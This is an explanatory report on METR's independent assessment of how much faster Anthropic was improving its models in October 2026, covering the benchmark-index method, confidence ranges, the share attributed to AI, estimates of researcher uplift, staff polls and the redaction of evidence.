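METR later estimated the pace of progress itself. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

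The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This measures the change in how quickly new models improve, and did not involve timing researchers with and without AI.

According to Bot Mutiny, the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and other reasonable choices in the analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

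In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. He argues that the unreleased internal models rule out that reading. Including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. That share is a judgement, because METR could not compare Anthropic's progress with what it would have been without AI. METR acknowledges that it may have given too little weight to other causes,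 to the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check, or to reasons why Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. It may also have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

The assessment therefore gives only a very rough idea of how much faster people work. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. By Greenblatt's rule, that would require a researcher uplift of about 2.9, close to Kwa's 2.83. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies uplifts from about 1.5 to 5.7, even if the 80% and the rule are exactly right. Agents that do research on their own could also speed up progress without making any person faster, although Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration still came from AI assisting people.

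The staff's estimates were much higher. In informal polls on the company's Slack, they said they worked up to 12 times as fast with the latest model as they would without AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

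Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.
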